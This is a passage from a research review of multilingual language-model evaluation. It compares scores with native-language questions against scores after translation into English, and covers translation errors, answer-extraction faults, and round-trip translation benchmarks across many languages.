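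*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Korean score of 54.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, but Wu and colleagues measured 40.2% for the same model on the same test. In Chinese, Spanish, German, Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian, Wu and colleagues' scores for Llama are equal or higher. Similarly, their scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 are about 4 to 7 points above Xuan and colleagues' scores for the older DeepSeek-V3 in those six languages, but 35 points below in Korean. Xuan and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt and Wu and colleagues used none, but this difference doesn't explain why only the Korean scores are lower.

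When two models from different developers both fail in one language with one prompt, the most likely cause is the prompt or the answer extraction. The English template requires replies to end with the word "Answer" and a letter. If Google Translate also turned "Answer" into Korean, a program looking for the English word would mark correct replies as wrong. DeepSeek's output could also be faulty. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus*, a page about the next version of the model, mentions fixes for mixed languages and faulty characters in earlier versions. Those faults could have lowered DeepSeek's score, but not Llama's. Reading a few dozen of the Korean replies would probably show which explanation is right.

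Until someone does, 3.9 points is a better estimate of the average gain over native instructions than 8.5.

### English instructions without a translation

Most of the 3.9-point gain comes from giving the instructions in English. With Korean left out, switching to English instructions raises the average by 3.7 points, and asking for a translation adds only another 0.2. In Yoruba, English instructions alone raise the score from 45.2% to 64.4%, slightly above the score with translation. The translation itself adds more than a point only in Sinhala and Swahili.

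Both the 45.2% and the 64.4% are native-language scores for Yoruba, and only the instructions differ. Anyone who compares translation only with the 45.2% will credit it with a gain that simply changing the instructions also produces. The same problem may affect Etxaniz and colleagues' results, because they used Google Translate to make prompts for the original-language condition when a dataset had none.

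Newer models may also translate without being asked. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that three families of open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, overwhelmingly reason in English, even when they answer in another language. Explicitly asking such a model to translate changes little, because if it misreads a Yoruba sentence while reasoning, it will probably misread it while translating too.

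### When another system translates

An outside translator can help with this problem. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1 to translate mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The test has 125 problems per language. The last column of the table shows a version of Qwen3-4B that they trained to call the translator selectively.

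| Language | Original question | Every question translated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Korean | 89.6 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Arabic | 89.3 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 92.8 | 89.1 |
| Thai | 83.7 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Bengali | 82.9 | 91.2 | 81.6 |
| Telugu | 66.7 | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| Swahili | 32.5 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 78.4 | 56.3 |
| Zulu | 8.0 | 88.5 | 87.2 |
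| **Average** | 64.4 | 88.6 | 82.9 |

Translating every question into English raised the average by 24.2 points, and Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu accounted for 20.3 of them. Qwen3-4B could solve most of these problems in English, since it reached 88.5% on the Zulu questions once they were translated. The result is weaker evidence of how much a stronger model would gain, because GPT-4.1, which did the translating, is much better at Yoruba and Zulu than Qwen3-4B. Translation would help less if the translator were no better at Yoruba than the model being tested.

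Translation can also help a lot in languages with more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model judged 17.9% of Romanian claims correctly, and 50.5% after machine translation into English. In Greek, its score rose from 24.7% to 64.2%. A Qwen model gained 8.4 points in Romanian and 4.2 in Greek. Llama scored 80% on the English version, so translation closed only about half of the gap in Romanian. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. A 30-point gap seems large for a language that translation systems handle well, so the test material and the grading are worth checking too.

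### Resource level and translation quality

Wu and colleagues argue that a language's resource level predicts the benefit of translation better than translation quality does. They measured quality by comparing each of the model's translations with the original English question using chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. On the tenth of questions with the lowest chrF scores, DeepSeek scored 53.2% with native instructions and 67.3% with translation, a gain of about 14 points, compared with about 9 points over all questions.

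Translation helped most where the translations were worst. Bad translations still reduced translate-test accuracy, which was 14 points lower in the worst-translated tenth than overall. But native-language accuracy was 19 points lower in that tenth than overall. The worst translations came mainly from low-resource languages, where the model also had the most trouble with the original text.

This analysis mixes all ten languages, so it can't separate the two causes. A fairer test would hold the language fixed and vary the translation, as Ebing and Glavaš did when they found that Google Translate gave much better results than NLLB. Developers may be able to use resource level to choose which languages to translate, but the gain also depends on translation quality.

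The native-language score is an even simpler guide, with lower scores generally gaining more from translation. Leaving out Korean, the four languages in which DeepSeek scored 88% or more gained at most 0.4 points. Hindi and Bengali, at 83–85%, gained 1.6 and 2.7. Swahili and Sinhala, at about 75%, gained 5.5 and 7.4, and Yoruba, at 45.2%, gained 18.8. Indonesian, which Wu and colleagues class as mid-resource, follows the same pattern as German. Part of this relationship is unavoidable because a low score has more room to rise. The rule also fails on some culture-bound tasks, where the original language gives the better score.

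### Choosing a method for each question

Even when translation makes no difference to the total, the two methods get different questions right. Wu and colleagues report what they call an oracle score, which is the share of questions that at least one method answers correctly. A system could reach it only by always knowing which of two answers was right. If N is the native-language score, T the score with translation and O the oracle score, then:

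- right only in the original language = O − T
- right only in translation = O − N
- right both ways = N + T − O

On the larger part of Global-MMLU that Wu and colleagues used for this analysis, DeepSeek answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in Yoruba, 61.6% in English translation and 72.8% in at least one of the two. So it answered 11.2% correctly only in Yoruba, 33.8% only in translation and 27.8% both ways. For Chinese, the corresponding scores were 86.4%, 86.0% and 90.5%. The Chinese and translated scores are almost equal, but DeepSeek answered 4.5% of the questions correctly only in Chinese and 4.1% only in translation.

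Some of this disagreement is due to chance. A model that answers inconsistently would get different questions right when given the same prompt twice, so the oracle score overstates what a good choice between methods could achieve. Running one method twice and calculating the oracle score across the two runs would show the size of the overstatement.

Results from Wu and colleagues' selection program suggest that the overstatement is large. They trained the program on questions that only one method had answered correctly, using features such as how many words the question and the reply share. With DeepSeek, it averaged 82.3% on Global-MMLU, compared with 81.7% for always translating and 88.3% for the oracle. It gained 0.6 of a possible 6.6 points over always translating.

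The program was more useful for Llama on MMLU-ProX, where it reached 58.5%, compared with 53.9% for always translating. Most of that improvement doesn't require judging individual questions, since translating only the Korean and Yoruba questions would have given 57.3%.

Asking a model to decide whether it needs a translation works badly. DeepSeek averaged 82.8% this way, below the 84.0% for always translating. Kang and Kim asked Qwen3-4B to report whether it had understood each question, and reran the question with a translation if it said it had not. Its Yoruba score was 5.1%, lower than without the option. They also found that models often express doubt about a question's meaning while reasoning, then give a confident answer anyway.

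Their solution was to train the model to act on such doubts. For each training problem, they sampled four replies to the original question and four with an English translation supplied. They counted the translation as useful if it raised the share of correct replies by at least half. The model first learned from examples of correct replies with and without translation. In a second stage, reinforcement learning gave it these rewards:

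- 1.1 for a correct answer after a useful translation
- 1 for a correct answer without a translation
- 0.9 for a correct answer after an unnecessary translation
- 0 for a wrong answer

The model was trained only on problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, but it also learned to request translations of questions in Yoruba and Zulu. Over four tests in mathematics and science, it averaged 54.4% with 20.3% of the questions translated. The original model averaged 44.9% without translation and 55.4% when GPT-4.1 translated everything. Running the trained model cost less than half as much as translating everything, partly because it also wrote shorter reasoning. Its main weakness was Yoruba, where it scored 22 points below full translation on the easier mathematics problems because it often didn't request a translation it needed.

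### Less room for gains in newer models

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of 2026 have less to gain from translation on the same kind of test. *다국어 AI 모델 벤치마크 언어별 주요 LLM 비교*, a ranking of models by language from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a short version of Global-MMLU. In August 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 95% in English and 92% in Hindi, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95% and 94%. The firm's Korean ranking, *韩语*, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 93%.

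Translation could therefore add only two or three points for Claude in these languages, unless it raised the score above the model's English level. These rankings don't measure the effect of translation, and high scores in Hindi and Korean are weak evidence of how models do in Yoruba or Zulu, where the older models gained most from translation. Testing the newest models in those languages with native instructions, English instructions and an outside translation would show how much translation still helps.

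### Does translation just restore the English original?

Global-MMLU, MMLU-ProX and MGSM all began as English tests, so translating their questions into English reverses an earlier translation. The result may be close to the original wording, which the model may have seen in training, perhaps with the answer. A question originally written in Swahili has no English original to recover, so translation might help less with it than these tests suggest.

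Translating back does recover most of the original in a high-resource language. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, used a DeepSeek model to translate 228 questions from OpenAI's Chinese version of MMLU back into English. They then compared three OpenAI models' scores on the original and back-translated questions:

| Model | Original English | Back-translated from Chinese |
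|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87.6 | 82.8 |

Across the MMLU questions and a smaller set of reading questions, the average loss was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). Lin and colleagues had removed the back-translations that differed most from the original, about 7% of the MMLU questions, so the loss might be larger without this filter.

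The objection predicts a small loss, but good translations would also produce one. The objection is also weaker for low-resource languages, where the gains are largest. After translation into English, DeepSeek scored 64.0% on the Yoruba questions and 87.5% on the Chinese ones. Both sets came from the same English test, so much of the original was evidently lost in translation into Yoruba and back.

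Wu and colleagues' chrF scores, which measure how closely each translation matches the original English, provide another test. If the gain came mainly from recognizing the original wording, translation should help most when the match is close, but the gain was largest when the match was poor. This evidence is indirect because the poor matches come mostly from languages the model handles poorly. Repeating the calculation within Yoruba or Swahili alone would remove that problem.

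Thellmann and colleagues addressed familiarity with MMLU in another way, by testing whether a model's score on translated MMLU helps predict its score on natively written exams after accounting for its size and general ability in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons, and the overall pattern held when they also accounted for the model's score on the English MMLU. So translated MMLU measures more than familiarity with the original. But the models read every question in the local language, so the result can't show how much translating the questions back into English would help.

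Three further experiments would answer the objection more directly:

- **Natively written questions on general subjects.** Researchers could take mathematics or science questions from Swahili or Yoruba exams and give them to a model both in the original and in English translation. The subject matters because questions about local life would mix this problem with the loss of cultural knowledge.
- **New questions.** If the English questions date from after the model's training cutoff, it cannot have memorized them. Translating them into Yoruba and back would show whether the gain persists.
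- **Reworded English questions.** A model that relies on remembered wording should do worse when someone rewrites the English original without changing its meaning or difficulty.

If translation raised scores about as much on the Yoruba exam questions as on Global-MMLU, the objection would be much weaker. If it raised scores only on tests translated from English, the published figures would overstate how much translation helps people who write their own questions.

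## What does translating into English leave out?

Translation into English removes anything in a question that English can't express, such as a pun or a polite verb ending. It also means the model doesn't have to write in the user's language. These omissions probably matter little on a test like Global-MMLU, where most questions cover general subjects and the answer is a letter, but they would matter to someone who wants help with a wedding speech in Korean.

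### Meaning that English can't carry

In Persian, saying that water doesn't drip from someone's hand means that the person is very stingy. *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models* (Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues, 2024) uses this idiom as an example. A literal English translation leaves the model to guess the meaning, while a freer one, such as "he is very stingy", states it.

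Wordplay is even harder to translate. *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning questions written by native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese, has English versions of its cultural and mathematical questions but not of its riddles, because no translation would keep their exact meaning. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints one of the Spanish questions, which asks how many dinner guests are men and how many are women. The speaker's boss has just brought "mi prima", which can mean "my female cousin" or "my bonus". An English translator has to choose one meaning, which settles part of the puzzle, and "cousin" doesn't show that the relative is female.

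Translation into English also loses levels of formality. *Gamsahaeyo* and *gamsahamnida* both mean "thank you" in Korean, but *gamsahamnida* is more formal. Even models that read the Korean can confuse these styles. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that language models judging politeness agreed with people at a rate of only 0.69. Adding a simple program that checks the Korean verb endings, which are lost in English translation, raised the rate to 0.94.

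The language of a question can also show which country it is about. One *CulturALL* example, written in Chinese, involves choosing flowers in late August. The model has to work out which Chinese festival falls then and what each flower means in China. An English version could be about any country, so the model has less reason to think of China.

Questions about the language itself may stop making sense in English. A Swahili grammar test might ask for the plural of *mti* ("tree"), which is *miti*. After translation, this becomes a question about the plural of "tree", and any wrong Swahili plurals among the options have no English equivalents.

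A single question can lose meaning in several of these ways. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a Swahili exam question about a proverb that contrasts an open hand, which stands for generosity, with something that stands for *inda*, or spite. The machine translation turned *inda* into "kindness", which removed the contrast. It also turned the answer option *joka la mdimu*, literally a big snake in a lime tree, into "long dragon". The model chose that option in Swahili but a different one in English.

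### Early results on idioms and similes

Khoshtab and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on idioms and similes, both in the original language and in Google's English translation. The instructions were in English both times, so they can't explain the differences. GPT-3.5 did much better on similes after translation. Gemini, the stronger model, did better on the original similes than on the translated ones in Indonesian, Persian and Sundanese, and slightly better on the original idioms overall.

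The best translator also depended on the task. GPT-3.5's own translations worked better than Google's for idioms in most of the high-resource languages, while Google's worked better for similes in Javanese, Kannada and Sundanese. Khoshtab and colleagues suggest that literal translation changes the meaning of idioms more often than that of similes. This is plausible because a comparison such as "cold as ice" usually keeps its meaning when translated word for word. But the idiom and simile tests cover mostly different languages, so their results are hard to compare.

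The idiom test probably understates the loss. Each idiom appears in a short conversation that hints at its meaning, and the model only has to choose between two interpretations. Gemini scored 96% on the Persian idioms without translation. When Khoshtab and colleagues made the idiom's literal meaning the wrong option in 60 Persian questions, GPT-4o mini got four more of them wrong. A literal translation would probably lead models to choose that option even more often.

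### Standard tasks and real requests

Liu and colleagues tested whether translation helps with real users' requests as well as with standard tasks. They began with six standard tasks, including mathematics problems, short factual questions and news summaries, in 24 languages. The table shows average scores for two models trained mainly on English. "ChatGPT" here is a version of GPT-3.5.

| Model and languages | Original question, native instructions | Original question, English instructions | Original question, reasoning in English | Google translation, reasoning in English |
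|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, high-resource | 50.8 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 61.4 |
| ChatGPT, low-resource | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.6 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, high-resource | 42.5 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama-2-70B, low-resource | 29.5 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 54.4 |

Translation had the highest average in every row, but for ChatGPT in high-resource languages, it was only 1.8 points ahead of reasoning in English about the original question.

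They also tested two models that are strong in Chinese, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat, on the Chinese versions of these tasks. Yi did best with translation, at 57.7 on average. Qwen did best with the original questions and English reasoning, at 65.7, compared with 64.2 for translation. The original language helped most with Qwen's news summaries, which scored 41.3 without translation and 31.3 with it. The score counts words shared with a reference summary in Chinese, so the English summaries had to be translated back into Chinese before grading.

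Liu and colleagues found that translation raised ChatGPT's score on the Chinese mathematics problems by 37.2 points, but Qwen's by only 2.8. Much of ChatGPT's gain came from the prompts, because only the translated version asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step in Chinese, ChatGPT scored only 8.8 points lower than with translation, and Qwen scored 1.6 points higher.

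To test real requests, Liu and colleagues sampled conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats with ChatGPT. They used 100 requests in most languages and 53 in Romanian and Norwegian. The models answered each request both in its original language and in English translation, and Google Translate put the English answers back into the user's language. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each version got the higher rating; the rest were ties.

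| Language | ChatGPT: original better | ChatGPT: translation better | Llama-2-70B: original better | Llama-2-70B: translation better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| Japanese | 39 | 34 | 24 | 49 |
| Spanish | 37 | 24 | 24 | 42 |
| Norwegian | 34 | 21 | 8 | 55 |
| Indonesian | 33 | 27 | 14 | 57 |
| Romanian | 30 | 21 | 25 | 55 |
| Korean | 28 | 38 | 25 | 46 |
| French | 27 | 27 | 23 | 40 |
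| Ukrainian | 24 | 40 | 13 | 48 |
| Vietnamese | 17 | 41 | 9 | 66 |

Llama did better with translation in all ten languages. ChatGPT did better with the original in six and with translation in three, but there were so few requests that only the Chinese and Vietnamese differences are clearly larger than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues repeated the test in five languages with 200 requests each and three different judges. All three rated ChatGPT's untranslated answers higher in Japanese and Chinese, and its translated ones higher in Korean, but the size of the difference varied by judge. In Chinese, the original won by 36% to 28% with GPT-4o as judge, and by 69% to 15% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

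Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the original language works better for tasks that depend on culture. GPT-4o judged that 30% to 74% of the requests, depending on the language, needed local cultural knowledge. When only those requests are counted, ChatGPT's lead with the original over the English translation grows in Spanish and Romanian. But in Indonesian, a 33–27 lead for the original becomes a 20–36 deficit, and in French, a tie becomes a 22–34 deficit. These subsets are small, and GPT-4o applied the label broadly, even to a request to turn a Chinese dialogue into a film script. Still, how well the model handles the language seems to matter at least as much as whether the request is cultural.

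### Why did English lower the CulturALL score?

CulturALL has 2,610 questions in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Each describes an everyday situation and has a short answer that GPT-4o can mark as right or wrong. *CulturALL* tested one system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, on both the original questions and English translations by GPT-4o. The system answered 44.48% of the originals correctly and 36.40% of the translations. The difference of 8.08 points, or about 211 questions, is far too large to be chance. English is one of the 14 languages, so if the comparison includes the English questions, the loss in the others was slightly larger.

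The team suggests that a question's original language reflects its cultural setting and that translation weakens this connection. This is plausible because annotators had to leave out explicit hints about the country, since people seldom say which one they are asking about. Highway speed limits were one suggested topic. A question about them in Serbian points to Serbia without naming it, but its English translation might have no single right answer.

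Translation faults that reviewers would notice are probably too rare to explain the loss of eight points. Reviewers checked every translation, and a final check of 100 random questions found no faults, so the true rate is probably below about 3%. Reviewers could still have missed subtler damage, especially since they could see the original question and its answer.

Web search might also explain part of the difference. Search raised the score on the original questions from 37.89% to 44.48%, and the model would lose some of that benefit if English questions led it to English web pages with less local information. The score on the English questions with search was close to the score on the original questions without search. An English score without search would help test this explanation, but the team didn't publish one.

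The choice of questions doesn't explain the result. The team removed questions that all 15 tested setups answered correctly in the original language, which should lower the original-language score more than the English one. Some of the "original" questions were also machine translations, because the team adapted posts from the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu and existing English questions. Translating these into English may do less harm than translating questions written by native speakers.

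A simple experiment would be to add the country's name to each English question. If the score returned to about 44%, the loss would come mainly from leaving out where the question was set, and developers could fix it in a product by adding one line to the prompt. If it didn't, the next step would be to have bilingual speakers redo the translations.

### Understanding a question and writing an answer

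Someone who asks a question in Yoruba needs an answer in Yoruba. A multiple-choice test in English or Yoruba can't show whether the model can write one, because the model only has to produce a letter. *The Art of Asking* (2025) therefore distinguishes multiple-choice tests from tasks such as translation, which measure the quality of a longer output.

Mathematics tests require longer answers, but the grader usually checks only the final number, so it would not detect a reply in the wrong language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, by Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, reports that Qwen3-32B replied in Swahili to only about half of a set of Swahili mathematics problems.

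Skorobogat and colleagues measure writing through round-trip translation. Their benchmark, LiT ("Lost in Translation"), starts with 200 English texts, including research abstracts, passages with implied meanings and slang. A model translates each text through a chain of four languages and back into English. Eight such chains produce 1,600 samples. The African chain, for example, goes through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic.

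Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compares the final English text with the original. It scores the text using MQM, which starts at 100 and subtracts 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. A score of 80 is a common threshold for a usable translation, and a text with many critical errors can score below zero.

The benchmark covers 22 model settings. These are the average scores for five of them, as of April 2026:

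| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 88.9 | 85.1 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (instruct) | 87.6 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 88.5 | 84.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84.6 | 72.9 | 13.6 | −21.0 |

The models' scores are close on the high-resource chains but far apart on the low-resource ones. Gemini averaged 75.4 on the African and South American chains, and the next model, Qwen3.5, averaged 43.7. The share of texts that reached 80 points fell from 97.0% to 59.2% for Gemini, and from 89.0% to 32.0% for Gemma, which came second on this measure.

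A model can evidently do well on translated multiple-choice questions and still write badly. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 81.0% of Wu and colleagues' Swahili questions correctly with translation, while the closely related V3.2-Exp scored 13.6 on the African chain. The comparison is rough because the chain also includes Hausa and Amharic. A chain can't show which language caused the errors, which build up from one step to the next. Skorobogat and colleagues deliberately made the test demanding, but they agree that testing each language separately would be more informative.

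### How well do other tests predict writing ability?

Skorobogat and colleagues also compared several tests with the ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They used six models in three pairs, each with one model that used extended reasoning and one that didn't. Round-trip translation scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the LMArena ratings, compared with −0.09 for MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition mathematics problems, and −0.26 for INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test with regional questions. The MT-AIME24 scores did, however, have a correlation of 0.94 with the models' results on a similar English test.

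Six models are too few to establish that the link is weak, since a correlation of −0.09 from six points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. One Qwen model's errors are better evidence of a weak link. All its mistakes on MT-AIME24 in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning, not from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of its mistakes in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in knowledge. Better reasoning or more knowledge could therefore raise these scores without improving the model's writing.

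The 0.94 correlation for round-trip translation comes from seven high-resource languages, including French, Japanese and Russian, so it is not evidence that the low scores for chains with Quechua or Hausa match what speakers of those languages would say.

### Objections to round-trip testing

The best-known objection is that a good final text doesn't prove the intermediate text was good. A model could write stiff or overly casual Korean and still translate it back into natural English. Skorobogat and colleagues tested this with 60 extra sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone. The models ranked nearly the same as on the main test, with a correlation of 0.95. In the samples they read, strong models often kept awkward phrasing when translating it onwards, so it was still visible in the final text.

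This reply is only partly convincing, because the extra sentences went through the same kind of round trip. If the method misses a type of error, it would do so in both tests. Politeness is a likely example, since the formal and less formal Korean "thank you" come back as the same English words. Speakers of the languages would need to read some of the intermediate texts to find such errors.

An older objection is that a translation system can get a good result by copying English words unchanged. Early statistical systems did this, but Skorobogat and colleagues argue that modern ones don't. You could easily check this with a program that identifies the language of each intermediate text.

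Using a language model as judge is less of a problem here than in most multilingual tests, because Grok only has to compare two English texts. The ranking also stayed much the same when the judge gave an overall score from 0 to 100 instead of counting errors. But with the overall score, Qwen3.5's low-resource average was 64.4 instead of 43.7, and Gemini's was 79.4. Other models score far worse than Gemini on either scale, but the size of the gap depends on how heavily the scale penalizes serious errors.

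Round trips also leave out original writing, because the model always starts from an English text. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) tests original writing more directly. Models write several sentences in answer to questions composed in Khmer. A program scores the answers by looking for keywords and comparing short sequences with reference answers from nine families of models, so the test needs no language model as judge. The rankings agreed with a native speaker's ratings. The method needs correct and varied reference answers, which may be hard to get in languages that the models write badly.

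### When the translated score is the right one

Some products translate messages into English first, and for them the translate-test score is the relevant one. Suppose a bank translates customers' Swahili messages so that a model can send each one to the right department. Customers never see the model's output, so the bank needs to know how often messages translated by its own system reach the right department, which the model's score on the original Swahili doesn't measure.

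If the bank also replies to customers, it should test the translated replies, as Liu and colleagues did with real requests. It should also ask Swahili speakers to read them, because an accurate reply can be rude or hard to understand.

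## How far do bad translations and grading errors distort the scores?

On MGSM, a set of 250 translated mathematics problems, bad translations and grading errors produced nearly all of the gap between English and other languages for the strongest models. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) corrected the questions and the answer extraction but kept the models and prompts the same. After these corrections, GPT-5's scores in any two languages differed by at most 1.6 points, or four questions.

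### Lower in French than in Swahili

In the original results, GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili, 15 points higher than in French, although French has far more training data. French was also the worst language for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three companies are unlikely to have trained models with the same weakness in French, so the low French scores more likely came from the test itself.

Peter and colleagues examined questions that models solved in some languages but not in others. Sometimes the model was wrong, but in many other cases the question was mistranslated or the grading program misread a correct answer.

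### Mistranslated questions

Some of the translators' mistakes change the answer. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version applies the discount to every glass after the first. For 16 glasses, the English price is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64, and the German price is $5 + 15 × $3 = $50. A model that reads the German correctly is therefore marked wrong.

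Another German question asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English asks how many are not. A third changes "5 less" to "5 times less". Some errors do no harm. One translation says Thursday instead of Tuesday, but most models inferred the intended day.

The English originals had faults too, and Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 questions. In one, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the answer key is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. Models still scored very well on the original English questions, which Peter and colleagues note they may have seen in training. That would raise the English score and widen the apparent gap between English and other languages.

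### Decimal commas and Bengali digits

The original grading program came from Kaggle, a website for data science. It finds the word for "answer" in the model's reply, deletes all commas after it and takes the last number. If that number contains a dot, the program treats it as a decimal point and removes any zeros at the end. These steps work for English but not for some other ways of writing numbers:

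| Model's answer | Meaning | What the program extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (English style) | two thousand | 2000 |
| 2.000 (French reply) | two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 (French reply) | two thousand | 000 |
| 18,00 (French reply) | eighteen | 1800 |
| ১৮ (Bengali digits) | eighteen | ১৮, which doesn't match 18 |

Peter and colleagues' replacement takes the last number in the reply, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and removes the remaining commas, dots and spaces. They also convert Bengali digits. The replacement would turn 2.5 into 25, but every MGSM answer is a whole number. They warn that it needs revision before it is used for other tasks.

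They also tested each correction separately. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Model and language | Original test | New extraction only | New questions only | Both | Gap to English with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4 | 91.2 | 97.2 | 100.0 | +0.4 |
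| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | −8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | −7.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | −18.4 |

In German, the whole improvement came from the new questions. In Bengali, the new extraction alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score by 41.2 points, while the new questions alone made no real difference.

Extraction faults can also change which model looks better. On the original Bengali test, Gemma 3 12B scored 74.0%, well ahead of Gemma 3 27B. With both corrections, the 27B model scored 91.2% and the 12B model 85.6%. In French, the corrections cut DeepSeek V3's lead over GPT-5 from 11.2 points to 0.4.

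These faults are a particular problem when comparing native-language evaluation with translate-test. A mistranslated question usually lowers both scores, but an extraction fault may lower only the native-language score, because under translate-test the model normally replies in English, with English number formatting. With the original program, Gemma 3 27B's gain from translating the Bengali questions could have appeared about 41 points larger than it was. A similar fault probably explains DeepSeek's very low Korean score on Global-MMLU.

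### What remains after the corrections

Even after the corrections, GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored only 81.2% in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English. The corrections reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 18.4, or 46 questions. GPT-5 answered 98.4% of the same Swahili questions correctly, so few of them can be unanswerable. GPT OSS 20B's next-lowest score was 94.8%, in Bengali, so its weakness is mostly specific to Swahili.

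Gaps of about 12 points also remained for Gemma 3 12B in Swahili and Bengali. Peter and colleagues conclude that bad data was the main problem for strong models, while weaker models may still be limited by their ability in other languages.

Their correction method tends to raise scores. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate questions that most of the strong models got wrong, then repeated this, or reworded the English, until models could solve each one. If a correct French translation was hard for models to understand, this process could have replaced it with an easier one. Scores near 100% therefore don't prove that the models have no difficulty with French.

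The new extraction doesn't have this problem, and it added 10 points to GPT-5's French score without changing the questions. To check the rest, professional translators could retranslate all 250 questions without seeing which ones the models had missed. MGSM is now too easy to show differences between the best models, and Peter and colleagues expect that harder tests might still show large gaps.

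### The cost of a translation error

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of translation errors on other tests. It uses EU20, a set of English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. The researchers had language models mark the translation errors in 651 items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and looked at how eight other models had answered those items.

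Their main calculation estimates the probability of a correct answer to a translated question:

Pr(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English question correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ turns the total into a probability. Including E matters because a question may be hard in every language.

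A correct answer was 6–8 points less likely when the translation contained an error, depending on which model had marked the errors. For questions that the model could answer in English, the difference was 6–11 points. GPT-5.2, whose markings agreed best with those of professional translators, found at least one error in the translations used for 63% of the answers. Its markings give an estimated loss of 6.76 points per faulty question, so translation errors would lower the overall score by about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points.

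Some of the errors are easy to overlook. In a question about morality, a French translation changed "wrong" to *faux*, which means factually false. A Slovenian translation changed feet to metres, which ruined the calculation. A Danish one turned a question about stopping distance into one about stopping time.

The link may not be entirely causal, because long or technical questions could be harder both to translate and to answer in another language. The markings are also unreliable, since GPT-5.2's agreement with the professional translators was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the languages are European ones that DeepL supports, so the average loss could be quite different in Yoruba.

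Removing the estimated effect of translation errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models. Thellmann and colleagues compare the errors to a roughly equal penalty for every model. A machine-translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models in Danish. But the penalty may differ between languages, so the same test can mislead about whether a model is worse in Danish than in French.

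### Latvian and Giriama

In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) tested whether human editing is worth the effort. They translated 112 MMLU questions into Latvian with a free translation service, and a fluent speaker then corrected errors that could confuse a reader. Six models from 2024 averaged 71.3% on the machine translation, 74.3% on the edited version and 83.6% in English.

The 3.0-point difference was not statistically significant, and Etori and colleagues suggest that machine translation may be sufficient for languages like Latvian. But 112 questions are too few to rule out a loss of that size, which is close to the 4.3 points Thellmann and colleagues reported. If the difference is real, translation errors account for about a quarter of the 12.3-point gap to English.

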